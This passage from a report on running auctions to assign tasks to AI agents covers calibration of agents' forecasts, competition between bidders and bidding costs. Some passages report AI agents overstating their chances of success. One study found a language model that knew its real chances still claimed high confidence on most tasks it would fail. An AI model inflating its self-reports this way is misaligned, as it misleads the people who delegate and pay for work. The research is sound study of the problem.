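| GLM-5.2 | Command line, easier and harder | 73% and 62% | 13 and 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Command line, easier and harder | 55% and 32% | 22 and 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line, easier and harder | 42% and 22% | 38 and 41 points |

The weaker a model was at the command-line tasks, the more it overestimated its chance of success. On one task, Qwen and GLM both forecast an 88% chance, but GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. An auction that used such forecasts without correcting them would favour Qwen, the small model, because it costs less to run.

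The conjectures are an extreme case because the model picked problems it predicted it would solve, so the list was bound to include many where that prediction was wrong. Agents that can choose which auctions to enter select tasks in a similar way.

Miscalibrated forecasts can still be informative. Khaitan and colleagues found that a random solved conjecture had a higher forecast than a random unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and only 5 of the other 70. An assigner could therefore use the model's ranking but replace its percentages with observed success rates, though those rates are rough because they are based on only nine successes.

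Models also differ in whether they overrate or underrate their work. *AgentTime* (2026) compared agents' own scores for finished programs with the official scores. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its work, in several cases giving itself more than 90% when the real score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 underrated its work most of the time, typically by more than 10 points. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. Both studies asked for these judgements after the work, whereas a bid comes before it. If the same errors carry over to bids, GPT-5.6 Sol would win too much work and Opus 5 too little.

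Corrections therefore have to be specific to each model, and probably to each version. Models may be unable to identify their own version. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found in quick tests that recent models underestimate their general capabilities, and that Claude Fable 5.2 rates itself about the same as Haiku 5.5, a smaller-tier model. Letting models test themselves with code and web access barely changed their estimates.

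### What the assigner can learn without asking

Even an accurate forecast adds nothing if the assigner could have made it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well twelve models and variants predict their own behaviour. On a test of ability across subjects, only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to a model, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. Even after seeing the exact questions, a model made predictions that had a correlation of only 0.43 with its own results, compared with 0.83 for the other models' average results. An assigner with a table of past results would therefore have had little reason to ask the models for forecasts.

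Models had no advantage in reading their own records either. Across eight kinds of behaviour, an outside model given a model's history predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did from the same history (a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19). An earlier study, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), similarly found that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at judging whether Llama's answers were correct.

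The assigner can also estimate costs without asking the agents. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) describes a small model that reads each task and whose internal activity predicts the success and cost of larger models. Using the cost predictions reduced spending at equal accuracy on eight of nine datasets. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts an agent's remaining token use while it works, without extra calls to a language model. These forecasts could help an assigner stop a run that is going over budget.

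This evidence is strongest when the assigner can test the same models that would bid. Studying a model on its own can't reveal an outside supplier's private archive or unused computers. MarketBench doesn't test this case either, because all six models saw the same information. Bids are therefore most likely to be worth collecting from suppliers whose circumstances differ in ways the assigner can't observe, and least likely from a company's own agents.

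### Testing forecasts before holding an auction

An assigner can measure the value of its agents' forecasts without running a market:

1. Take a sample of recent tasks and ask every agent for its chance of success and its cost on each.
2. Run every agent on every task and record the results.
3. Use half of the sample to correct the forecasts. For example, if an agent succeeded on 60% of the tasks for which it stated about 90%, read its 90% as 60%.
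4. On the other half, compare the average gain from the best direct method, from the corrected forecasts combined with the assigner's own records, and from the best choice in hindsight.

Suppose the direct method gains $5.00 per task, the corrected forecasts raise that to $5.20, and perfect choices would gain $7.30. The forecasts then add 20 cents of a possible $2.30, so bidding is worthwhile only if it costs less than 20 cents per task.

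This test avoids much of the noise in the live market experiment. All three figures come from the same recorded attempts, so any differences between them come only from tasks where the methods choose different agents. But no money is at stake during the test, and outside suppliers may exaggerate when it is.

### Track records and calibration training

The simplest remedy is to show each agent its own record. Before repeating the MarketBench forecasts, Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short summary of its success rate, its average stated chance of success and how much it typically underestimated its token use on the other tasks. Where they had enough data, they added the model's results on tasks from the same project.

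| Measure, six models together | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated chance (actual success 79.0%) | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Brier score | 0.184 | 0.169 |
| Skill | −0.107 | −0.022 |
| Estimated tokens as a share of actual | 19% | 25% |
| Average auction profit per task | 8.5 cents | 8.2 cents |

Showing agents a summary of their past results corrected most of the bias in their average stated chance of success, but their forecasting skill stayed slightly negative and profit did not rise. It also shifted wins from Gemini towards the OpenAI models. An agent can learn from such a summary how good it usually is, which the assigner already knows, but it learns little about the task in front of it.

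The assigner can instead correct the forecasts itself, as Agora does before it compares bids. This doesn't depend on whether an agent follows instructions, but it needs enough past forecasts from each agent and has to start again when the agent changes.

The accuracy of agents' estimates also depends on how the assigner asks for them. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate, and that asking agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than an ordinary review afterwards, though the differences weren't always significant.

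Developers can also train agents to predict their own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for both completing tasks and stating an accurate chance of success. The accuracy reward was 1 minus the squared difference between the stated chance and the result. If the real chance is 60%, stating 60% scores 0.76 on average and stating 90% scores 0.67, so the model does best by stating the real chance. On simulated household tasks, training reduced the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 42 points to under 12 without making the model worse at the tasks.

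The trained agent improved mainly at recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail, and was less good at telling whether a particular attempt was going well. This suits bidding, because a bidder has to judge a task before starting it. But the improvement may not carry over to new kinds of work. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their accuracy on factual questions before answering. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked how often they were right. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer, so a model that always made the same mistake would be confident in it. Developers should therefore train agents on the kinds of task they will bid for, and test them again when the work changes.

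### Penalties for failure

Penalties make only some agents more careful. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could do about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

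Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mainly by declining more work, and they hardly got better at telling which contracts they could complete.

Penalties can even help an overconfident agent win. Suppose the agent that states a 93% chance of success when its real chance is 80% competes with a rival that accurately states its own 80% chance. Each attempt costs the overconfident agent 20 cents and the rival 15. Without a penalty, the overconfident agent bids 22 cents and loses to the rival's bid of 19. With a $2 penalty, it bids 37 cents and beats the rival's bid of 69. The penalty makes the bids depend more on the stated chance, which the overconfident agent has wrong. The assigner should therefore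 correct the forecasts before adding a large penalty.

Payment by result is still better than a fee for being chosen. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analysed an agent that collects a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whatever the result. They proved that consistently honest reports can't be an equilibrium in a two-round version. If the user believed every report, a failure after a confident claim would look like bad luck, so a false claim wouldn't damage the agent's reputation.

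They then replaced the agent with a language model that was told its real chance of success, which ruled out honest mistakes. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that this exaggeration eliminated 68% of what the user and agent could have gained from delegation. A user who understood how the agent exaggerated could have recovered less than a third of that loss, because the agent made the same confident claim about many tasks it could do and many it couldn't.

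## Check how much competition there is

An agent has no reason to ask for a low price unless a rival could take the job, even if it forecasts its costs perfectly. The price the assigner pays therefore depends on how many agents compete for the task and how close they are to one another.

### How the number of bidders affects the price

Suppose every agent is certain to complete a task, and each agent's cost is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. The costs of n agents divide that range into n + 1 gaps with the same average length. The lowest cost therefore averages 1/(n + 1), and the second-lowest, which sets the price in a second-price auction, averages 2/(n + 1).

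| Agents | Average lowest cost | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The difference between the two columns is the winner's profit. A first-price auction would give the same average payment, as in the earlier example with three agents.

The benefit of extra bidders shrinks quickly. A third agent lowers the average payment by 0.17, but a tenth lowers it by only 0.02. Competition is also stronger when agents' costs are close together. If two agents' costs both fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the winner's average profit is 0.07, less than the 0.10 it would make against eight rivals with costs spread from 0 to 1.

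### One more bidder or a better offer

An assigner that knows only one suitable agent can still bargain. *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) compares the value of bargaining power with the value of one more bidder. Its main example is the sale of a company, but the reasoning also applies to buying, so the figures below describe an assigner with a task worth 1.

With one agent, the assigner's best approach is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the agent's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, it accepts a price of p with probability p, and the assigner gains 1 − p. The average gain, p × (1 − p), peaks at 0.25 when the price is 0.5. With two agents and a plain second-price auction, the assigner pays 0.67 on average and gains 0.33, without any bargaining.

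The offer is better for the assigner when the first agent's cost is below 0.5, leaving it with 0.50 compared with about 0.46 from the auction. When the cost is above 0.5, the agent refuses the offer and the assigner gets nothing, whereas the auction yields about 0.21.

Bulow and Klemperer prove more generally that a plain auction with one extra bidder beats any negotiation without that bidder. The next table extends the example. The best reserve price is 0.5 in every row.

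| Agents | Assigner's gain in a plain auction | Added by the best reserve | Added by one more agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

An assigner should therefore usually look for another bidder before refining its offer. Bulow and Klemperer also advise against accepting a good private offer in return for not inviting a rival. Negotiating first doesn't help either, because the agents know that an auction will follow if the talks fail.

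The proof assumes that bidders don't mind risk, their private information is independent and their costs come from the same distribution. It also assumes that every bidder is "serious", meaning its cost never exceeds the task's value. In the example with one agent, the newcomer must be serious at least 75% of the time for the auction to match the fixed offer, since 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.25.

AI agents often don't meet these conditions. In the earlier document search, where the agents' costs were 30, 50 and 80 cents, adding a fourth agent with a cost of 90 cents would leave the price at 50 cents. The comparison also assumes that the assigner doesn't know the agent's cost. If it knows the cost is 0.3, it can offer slightly more and keep almost 0.7, which is more than it would average in an auction with five agents. An assigner may be able to estimate an agent's cost fairly well from published token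 prices and records of past use.

The 1996 result also leaves out the cost of bidding. Bulow and Klemperer (2009) find in *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?* that when bidding is expensive, it is always more efficient to let potential bidders decide one after another whether to enter. A simultaneous auction usually earns the auctioneer more, though, because an early bidder in the sequential process can scare off later ones with an aggressive bid.

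### When buyers have private information too

Some markets have many buyers as well as many agents, and both sides have a reason to misstate what a trade is worth to them. *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) gives the example of a seller who would accept $48 and a buyer who would pay $52. If both figures were public, a mediator could set a price of $50 and both would gain. But if the figures are private, and the buyer thinks the seller might accept $25 while the seller thinks the buyer might pay $75, both may hold out for a better price and lose the deal.

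Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can fully solve this problem for one buyer and one seller. Their theorem applies when the possible costs and values overlap, so that nobody knows in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. No mechanism can then complete every worthwhile trade if both sides may refuse to take part and nobody subsidises the market. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, lists what a designer can give up:

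- **A balanced budget.** Under VCG payments, the buyer in the example would pay $48 and the seller would receive $52. Somebody would have to supply the missing $4, which is the whole gain from the trade.
- **Some worthwhile trades.** Suppose two companies value a task at $9 and $7, and two agents have costs of $2 and $4. A rule by Preston McAfee cancels the less valuable trade and uses its bids as prices. The $9 company pays $7, the $2 agent receives $4, and the market's operator keeps $3. Everyone reports honestly, but the market loses $3 of a possible $10. In a market with fifty trades, it would lose at most the least valuable of the fifty.
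- **Voluntary participation.** A firm can order its own departments and agents to trade.

Aldridge also lists truthfulness, but giving it up doesn't help, because the theorem covers every mechanism's equilibria, including those where traders misstate their values. The theorem matters less when a task is clearly worth doing. If a bug fix is worth at least $5 to every buyer and costs every agent at most $2, a posted price of $3 always leads to a trade, though not necessarily with the cheapest agent.

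The loss also shrinks quickly as traders join. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) proves that in a double auction with m buyers and m sellers, the amount by which traders misstate their values shrinks at least in proportion to 1/m, and the resulting loss in proportion to 1/m². Ten times as many traders would cut the misstatement to roughly a tenth and the loss to roughly a hundredth. Numerical examples for a slightly different double auction, in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989), suggest that six traders on each side are enough to achieve almost all the gains from trade.

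These results assume that traders bid sensibly, and language models don't always do so. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a double auction that should have produced six trades per round. Agents in the condition labelled GPT Large averaged 2.2 to 3.8 trades, and the market achieved 36% to 67% of the possible gains. The agents kept improving their offers by one cent and ran out of time before buyers' and sellers' prices met. Longer rounds might have allowed more trades. For comparison, Aldridge cites a 1993 experiment in which programs that bid at random, but never at a loss, came close to the efficiency of human traders.

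A market's operator can avoid this stalemate by collecting sealed bids and matching them all at once. This also helps when traders are scarce, because each has more time to find a match. According to the simulations in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), periodic matching slightly beats continuous trading in very thin markets. In busier markets, it only delays trades.

### How much welfare a first-price auction can lose

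When competition is weak, a first-price auction can also give the task to the wrong agent, because the best one may shade its bid too much.

The price of anarchy is the share of the best possible welfare that an auction achieves in the worst case when agents bid strategically. Trivedi and colleagues start from earlier results for first-price auctions. When agents' values are independent but come from different distributions, the share is at least 1 − 1/e², about 86.5%. With no restriction on the values, it is at least 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%.

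They then show that close rivals improve the guarantee. Their forward auction has a competitive floor if at least two agents always value the right to do the task at some fraction α of the average best value or more. The auction then preserves at least this share of the best possible welfare:

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

The proof shows that the winning bid can't be below the floor. If it were, at least two agents would profit from winning at a slightly higher price, and at least one of them would be losing and so would raise its bid. Since agents don't bid more than their values, this guarantees a share α of the best welfare. The auction also delivers at least 1 − 1/e of the remaining 1 − α, and adding the two gives the formula.

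| Floor as a share of the average best value (α) | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.50 | 82% |
| 0.75 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 96% |
| 1 | 100% |

Rivals aren't always available or suited to a task. Suppose at least m agents reach the floor except in a fraction ε of cases. The guarantee becomes

(1 − 1/e) + α × (1/e − S), where S = [ε^(m−1) × (m − (m − 1)ε)]^(1/m)

If S is greater than 1/e, the guarantee falls back to 63%. With a floor of 0.90 that fails 10% of the time, the guarantee is still 63% with two agents, but rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen. Extra agents therefore help mainly as backups, and only if they can reach the floor.

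Few agents may be able to do a task that requires several abilities. In an example by Trivedi and colleagues, each of 100 models has an 80% chance of having any given ability. On average, only about 13 of them can do a task that requires nine abilities. With 20 models, the average would be fewer than three.

### A simulated market with 110 models

These guarantees describe the worst case. To estimate the typical welfare loss from a first-price auction, Trivedi and colleagues simulated one with 110 of the language models in EmbedLLM, a collection of the models' scored answers to more than 30,000 questions. They estimated each model's chance of success on a question from its results on the 16 most similar questions. They then subtracted a cost based on the model's size and treated the result as the model's value for that question.

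They also sorted the questions into 20 clusters. Each model knew a question's cluster, its own value for the question and how its rivals' values varied within the cluster. The researchers adjusted the bids repeatedly until no model could gain much by changing its bid. To look for bad outcomes, they repeated the process but had each model consider only bids that gave up no more than 5% of its best possible profit, and choose the one that harmed total welfare most.

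| Method | Share of the best welfare, all questions | Share in the method's worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.2% | 8.3% |
| One model for everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| First-price auction | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, harmful bidding | 98.8% | 93.0% |

Trivedi and colleagues also tested smaller markets of two, five and ten models. They drew 100,000 random groups of each size, and the large majority preserved more than 95% of the best welfare.

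The most useful comparison is between four hand-picked groups of four models. All four groups could achieve almost the same welfare if every question went to its best model, so the differences between them come mainly from competition. The losses are calculated assuming harmful bidding.

| Group | Average gap between best and second-best value | Winner's bid below its value by | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
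| Four similar generalists | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four generalists with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Two strong, two weak | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% |
| One strong, three weak | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% |

Every group had four bidders, but the loss ranged from 0.4% to 5.1%. It fell from 5.1% to 0.8% when the group had a second strong model, even though half the group was still weak. Close rivals therefore matter more than the number of bidders.

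The shading column also matters to an assigner that pays outside suppliers. The group with two strong models lost less than 1% of total welfare, but the winner bid 22% below its value and kept the difference. Switching to second-price rules wouldn't remove that profit, because the winner would keep the gap between its value and the runner-up's. Trivedi and colleagues studied only total welfare and left the auctioneer's revenue to later work.

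### What a router with the same estimates would achieve

The auction scored almost 10 points higher than a router that picked the best model for each cluster. This doesn't show that bidding beats direct assignment, because the bidders used an estimate for every question, while the router used only the question's cluster. The same estimates define the best possible welfare, so a router that picked the model with the highest estimate for each question would score 100% by definition, slightly more than the auction.

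Such a router would be easy to build, since the nearest-neighbour router described earlier could be adapted for it. The simulation therefore shows that strategic bidding wastes little of the agents' information, but it can't show whether agents have any information that a router lacks.

The size of the lead is also doubtful. An estimate based on 16 questions can make a model look good by luck, and both the auction and the theoretical optimum favour whichever models look best. If all 110 models had a 50% chance of success and their results were independent, the highest estimate among them would average about 81%. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. The router that knows only a question's cluster benefits little from luck because it averages over about 1,500 questions, so its disadvantage would probably shrink if the researchers scored all the methods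 on the models' actual answers. In LLMRouterBench, for example, choosing the best model for each dataset did slightly better than the best router that judged individual questions.

The simulation also gave bidders their exact estimated values, whereas the models in MarketBench predicted both their success rates and their costs inaccurately. Trivedi and colleagues add that agents that are still learning to bid, or that follow simple rules of thumb, could do much better or worse than the equilibrium. These objections apply less to the comparison between the groups of four, because the researchers estimated the values the same way for every group.

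### Adding competition to a thin market

If outside agents lack a close rival, the assigner can supply one. Suppose the software company owns the medium agent and an outside supplier offers the large one for bug fixes. The large agent's expected gain on a bug is $7.00, and a supplier that knows the company has no alternative can keep nearly all of it. But if the company can use its own medium agent for a gain of $6.50, the supplier can keep at most 50 cents.

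Trivedi and colleagues analyse a market platform that announces the value of its own model for each question and then bids exactly that amount. Their guarantee becomes

(1 − 1/e) + (1/e) × (average value of the platform's model / average best value)

This is the earlier formula with the platform's model in place of the floor. Its condition is easier to meet because the platform's model only has to be good on average, while the floor has to hold on every task. If the platform's model has 75% of the average best value, the guarantee rises to 91%. As with any reserve price, the platform has to commit to its bid before it sees the others.

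The measured benefit was small because the simulated markets already worked well. Trivedi and colleagues simulated markets with the strongest model, random rivals and a platform model, which preserved about 98% of the best welfare on average. With five random rivals and harmful bidding, moving the platform's model into the top half of the ranking raised the worst results from about 94% to 96%. When the platform entered a copy of the best model, the worst results reached about 98%.

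A platform can also exclude weak agents before the auction. This stops an unsuitable agent from winning when a better one shades its bid too much, though it doesn't add competition. Trivedi and colleagues admitted a model to a cluster's auctions only if its average value there was at least a chosen fraction of the leader's. Fractions up to 0.6 left average welfare at about 99%. With five models and harmful bidding, they raised the worst results from 94.7% to 96.0%. Above 0.7, the filter began to remove models that would have been best on some questions. When only the leader could bid, average welfare fell to about 91%. The filter should therefore be lenient, and the assigner should test it on past tasks before using it.

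### Measuring competition for a task

To estimate how close the competition is, an assigner can use the same trial runs it would use to build a router. For each type of task, it calculates every agent's average gain and compares the two highest. These are the results for the software company's three agents.

| Task | Best agent's gain | Runner-up's gain | Runner-up behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | $7.00 (large) | $6.50 (medium) | 7% |
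| Find a document | $0.70 (small) | $0.50 (medium) | 29% |
| Draft a notice | $0.85 (medium) | $0.68 (small) | 20% |

All three tasks have the same number of bidders, but competition is closest for the bug. That changes if the large and medium agents have the same owner, who has no reason to let them undercut each other. The closest independent rival for the bug is then the small agent, whose gain of $3.90 is 44% below the highest gain. The assigner should therefore count owners rather than agents.

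Averages can also hide tasks on which one agent has no close rival. Two agents with the same average gain may be good at different bugs, like the generalists with different strengths in the simulation. If the sample is large enough, the assigner should also compare the agents on groups of similar tasks.

The runner-up also has to be available. In the document search, the second-price payment is 50 cents with the medium agent and 80 cents without it. If that agent is offline 20% of the time, the average payment rises to 56 cents. An agent that is often busy or offline lowers prices less than you would expect from its test results.

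If the best agent is far ahead of every independent rival, an auction will do little to lower its price. The assigner can instead look for another supplier, develop its own agent or make a fixed offer. A fixed offer is also the simplest choice when only one agent can do the work, since an auction with one bidder amounts to an offer at the reserve price.

### The Grid's order book

You can't tell how much competition there is in a marketplace for AI services from its rules alone. The Grid, a marketplace launched in 2025, sells inference, which means running a model to produce output. A buyer chooses a quality tier, such as text-prime or code-max, instead of a particular model. Each tier sets minimum standards for quality, speed and the length of text a model can handle. The Grid tests suppliers continuously, and the cheapest one that meets the standard fills each request.

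In March 2026, The Grid described its market as an order book that displayed all current offers to buy and sell. Tokens traded in units of one million, with input and output counted equally. The best price traded first, and earlier orders took priority when prices were equal. Buyers had to use their tokens within four hours of receiving them in their consumption account, and they paid nothing for failed or late responses.

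This design can create close rivals by making different models interchangeable. Any model that meets a tier's standard can compete for all of that tier's orders. But a supplier gets no higher price for exceeding the standard. The price is also for a quantity of tokens, not a completed task, so it can show that a supplier has spare capacity but not whether its model can fix a particular bug.

The Grid's *FAQs* say that suppliers compete on a live order book and that this pushes prices down. But as of April 2026, The Grid's *Market Participants* named only the company itself as a current supplier and said that several others would join "in due course". With a single seller, an order book works much like a posted price. Only the seller's decisions and the buyers' option of buying directly from a model provider limit what it charges.

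Low prices wouldn't prove that suppliers were competing either. In March, The Grid was offering new users a $25 credit and up to $60 a month in free inference, so the promotion could partly explain buyers' low costs. In its description from November 2026, the company mentions qualifying suppliers but doesn't name them or say how many there are. Before relying on such a marketplace for a good price, an assigner should ask how many independent suppliers recently filled orders in the tier it needs, how far apart their prices were, and how often at least two were available at the same time.

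## Count what bidding costs

Every extra bidder in an auction has to read the task and work out a bid, but only the winner's effort goes towards the finished work. A competitive auction can therefore take more work than it saves.

### Where the costs arise

The most obvious cost is the tokens agents use to prepare bids. In the document search, the small agent spends 30 cents and the medium agent 50. Suppose each of the three agents spends 5 cents preparing a bid. The auction then uses up 15 of the 20 cents the company would save by switching from the medium agent to the small one. If the company already has a rule that sends searches to the small agent, the auction adds 15 cents and saves nothing.

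A bid takes very few tokens if it is a quick guess. Fradkin and Krishnan's live market, which ran on such guesses, used about a third more tokens than GPT-5.2 alone, though that gap also reflects second attempts and differences in how the models work. But the assigner learned little from the guesses. An agent that reproduced the bug before bidding would know much more, but it would already have done part of the job.

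The delay depends on the deadline for bids, not the number of bidders, as long as they all prepare their bids at the same time. A 90-second wait hardly matters for an hour-long programming task, but it is too long for a search that a customer is waiting for.

Auctions also take people's time. Direct assignment needs a task description too, but an assigner who knows the agent can leave out more detail and clear up misunderstandings later. If an auction takes five extra minutes from a developer who costs $60 an hour, it adds $5, half the value of the bug. A program can rank numerical bids at almost no cost, but written proposals need a reader. If one task in 50 leads to a dispute that costs $5 to settle, disputes add an average of 10 cents per task, as much as the medium agent spends on drafting a notice.

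### How many agents to invite

Suppose again that every agent is certain to finish the task and that its cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The lowest of n costs averages 1/(n + 1), as in the previous section. If each bid costs k, the total expected cost is

1/(n + 1) + nk

The nth agent lowers the expected lowest cost by 1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1)), so it is worth inviting only if this saving exceeds k. When k is 0.01, the ninth agent saves 0.0111 and the tenth only 0.0091. Nine bidders are therefore best, with an expected total cost of 0.19, made up of 0.10 for the task and 0.09 for the bids.

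| Cost of one bid (k) | Best number of bidders | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 31 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.19 |
| 0.03 | 5 | 0.32 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.53 |

Picking an agent at random has an expected cost of 0.50, so the auction in the last row isn't worth holding. The break-even point is k = 1/12, or about 0.083, where auctions with two or three bidders have a total expected cost of exactly 0.50 and auctions with any other number of bidders have a higher one.

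An auction is worth holding only if bids are cheap relative to the spread in the agents' costs. If those costs range from zero to $2, a bid can cost up to 17 cents. If they range from $1.00 to $1.20, the limit is 1.7 cents, because even choosing the cheapest agent saves little.

Random choice is also a weak alternative. If the assigner's records let it choose agents whose cost averages 0.25, an auction does better only if each bid costs less than 1/56, about 0.018. Costs that don't depend on the number of bidders, such as writing the task description, don't change the best number of bidders, but they reduce the saving. With nine bidders at k = 0.01, an auction saves 0.31 over random choice before these costs, so it beats random choice only if they total less than 0.31.

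The winner can often reuse what it learned while preparing its bid, so only the losers' effort is wasted. With two bidders, if the winner can reuse everything, the limit on effort per bid for beating random choice rises from 1/12 to 1/6.

### When agents pay for their own bids

An outside supplier normally pays for its own bids, but the assigner still bears the cost indirectly. Levin and Smith (1994), in *Equilibrium in Auctions with Entry*, modeled a sale in which bidders must spend money to learn what an item is worth to them before they can bid. Bidders enter until their expected profit disappears, so the auctioneer bears the entry costs through the price. The same reasoning applies to buying.

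In the nine-bidder example, suppose the task is worth 1 to the assigner, which uses second-price rules with a reserve of 1. The average payment is 0.20, of which 0.10 covers the winner's work, 0.09 covers all nine agents' bidding costs in the long run and 0.01 is profit. An agent that joins eight others earns 1/90 on average before its bidding cost, and it lowers the expected lowest cost by the same amount. Its private gain from entering therefore matches the benefit to everyone. Levin and Smith prove that this holds in general when bidders' values are independent.

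Sometimes more agents could bid than the task can support. Nobody tells them which should stay out, so in Levin and Smith's equilibrium each enters at random with the same probability. As a result, too many agents may bid, or none may. In the following table, a task with no bids counts as a loss of 1.

| Cost of one bid | Agents invited | Average number of bids | Chance of no bids | Total expected cost |
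|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 9 | 0% | 0.190 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 9.8 | almost 0% | 0.195 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 0.490 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 3.2 | 2% | 0.536 |

Inviting too many agents does little harm when bids take little work to prepare, but it makes the auction worse than a random pick when they take a lot. Levin and Smith therefore advise limiting the number of qualified bidders for unique or technical items that are hard to evaluate. Fixing a difficult bug in an unfamiliar program fits that description, unlike writing a product notice.

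The best reserve price also changes when agents can choose whether to bid. The previous section's reserve of 0.5 for a task worth 1 was best because the number of bidders was fixed. If agents can stay away, such a reserve drives some of them out, and there is no spare profit for it to capture. Levin and Smith find that, with independent values, the auctioneer should then set no reserve stricter than its own valuation. A reserve may still be better than some buyers' rule of cancelling the auction whenever fewer than two bids arrive. *Managing Procurement Auction Failure* (2025) finds that even a fairly strict reserve may lead to far fewer failed auctions than this rule, at a lower procurement cost.

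In an earlier model by William Samuelson (1985), bidders already know their own costs and pay only to submit a bid, so only agents with costs below some cutoff bid. An agent at the cutoff wins only when nobody else bids. For nine such agents and a bidding cost of 0.01, the cutoff therefore solves (1 − cutoff)⁹ = 0.01, which gives about 0.40. On average 3.6 agents bid, and the total expected cost is 0.14, compared with 0.19 if all nine bid.

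An assigner can move its auction towards Samuelson's case by publishing a short summary that lets unsuitable agents drop out before they read any code. It can also do some of the investigation itself. If the main unknown is how deep the bug lies, every bidder has to investigate the same question. Levin and Smith show that too many bidders enter in such cases, and that the auctioneer gains by charging an entry fee. It seems simpler for a company with its own agents to have one of them diagnose the bug and include the diagnosis in the announcement.

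Inviting agents one after another also helps avoid duplicated effort, because later agents can see whether it is still worth entering. Bulow and Klemperer found that this is more efficient but usually earns the auctioneer less. However, in *When Should Sellers Use Auctions?*, Roberts and Sweeting (2013) use estimates from US Forest Service timber auctions to show that a simple sequential process can leave both the seller and the bidders significantly better off when entry is costly and stronger bidders are more likely to enter.

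### Checking agents one at a time

An assigner that pays for the checks itself can also run them one at a time. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best order for a problem in which Pandora faces a set of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward, and she pays a fee to open it. She can stop at any time and take the best reward she has found.

Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation price, u, which satisfies

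average of (reward − u, or zero if the reward is lower) = cost of opening the box

Each box has a reservation price, u. If Pandora already has a reward worth u, her expected gain from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. She opens the boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and stops when her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

Suppose a specialist agent would bring the company a gain of either $10 or nothing on a bug, with equal chances, and finding out which would cost $1. Its reservation price is $8, because a 50% chance of gaining $2 more than that is worth $1, the cost of the check. A generalist would bring either $6 or $4, also with equal chances, and checking costs 50 cents, so its reservation price is $5. Both agents bring an average of $5, but the company should check the specialist first, because a check is worth more when the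 answer could change the decision. The possible approaches give these results.

| Approach | Average gain after checking costs |
|---|---|
| Use either agent without checking | $5.00 |
| Check both, then choose | $6.00 |
| Follow Weitzman's rule | $6.25 |
| Check the specialist, and use the generalist unchecked if the specialist can't do it | $6.50 |

The last approach breaks one of Weitzman's conditions, that Pandora must open a box before taking its reward. An assigner doesn't have to meet this condition, but finding the best order without it is NP-hard. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an approximation to choose among language models. Its router sets aside at most one model that it may use unchecked and searches the others by Weitzman's rule. To decide which model to set aside, if any, the router simulates every option and follows the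 most promising plan.

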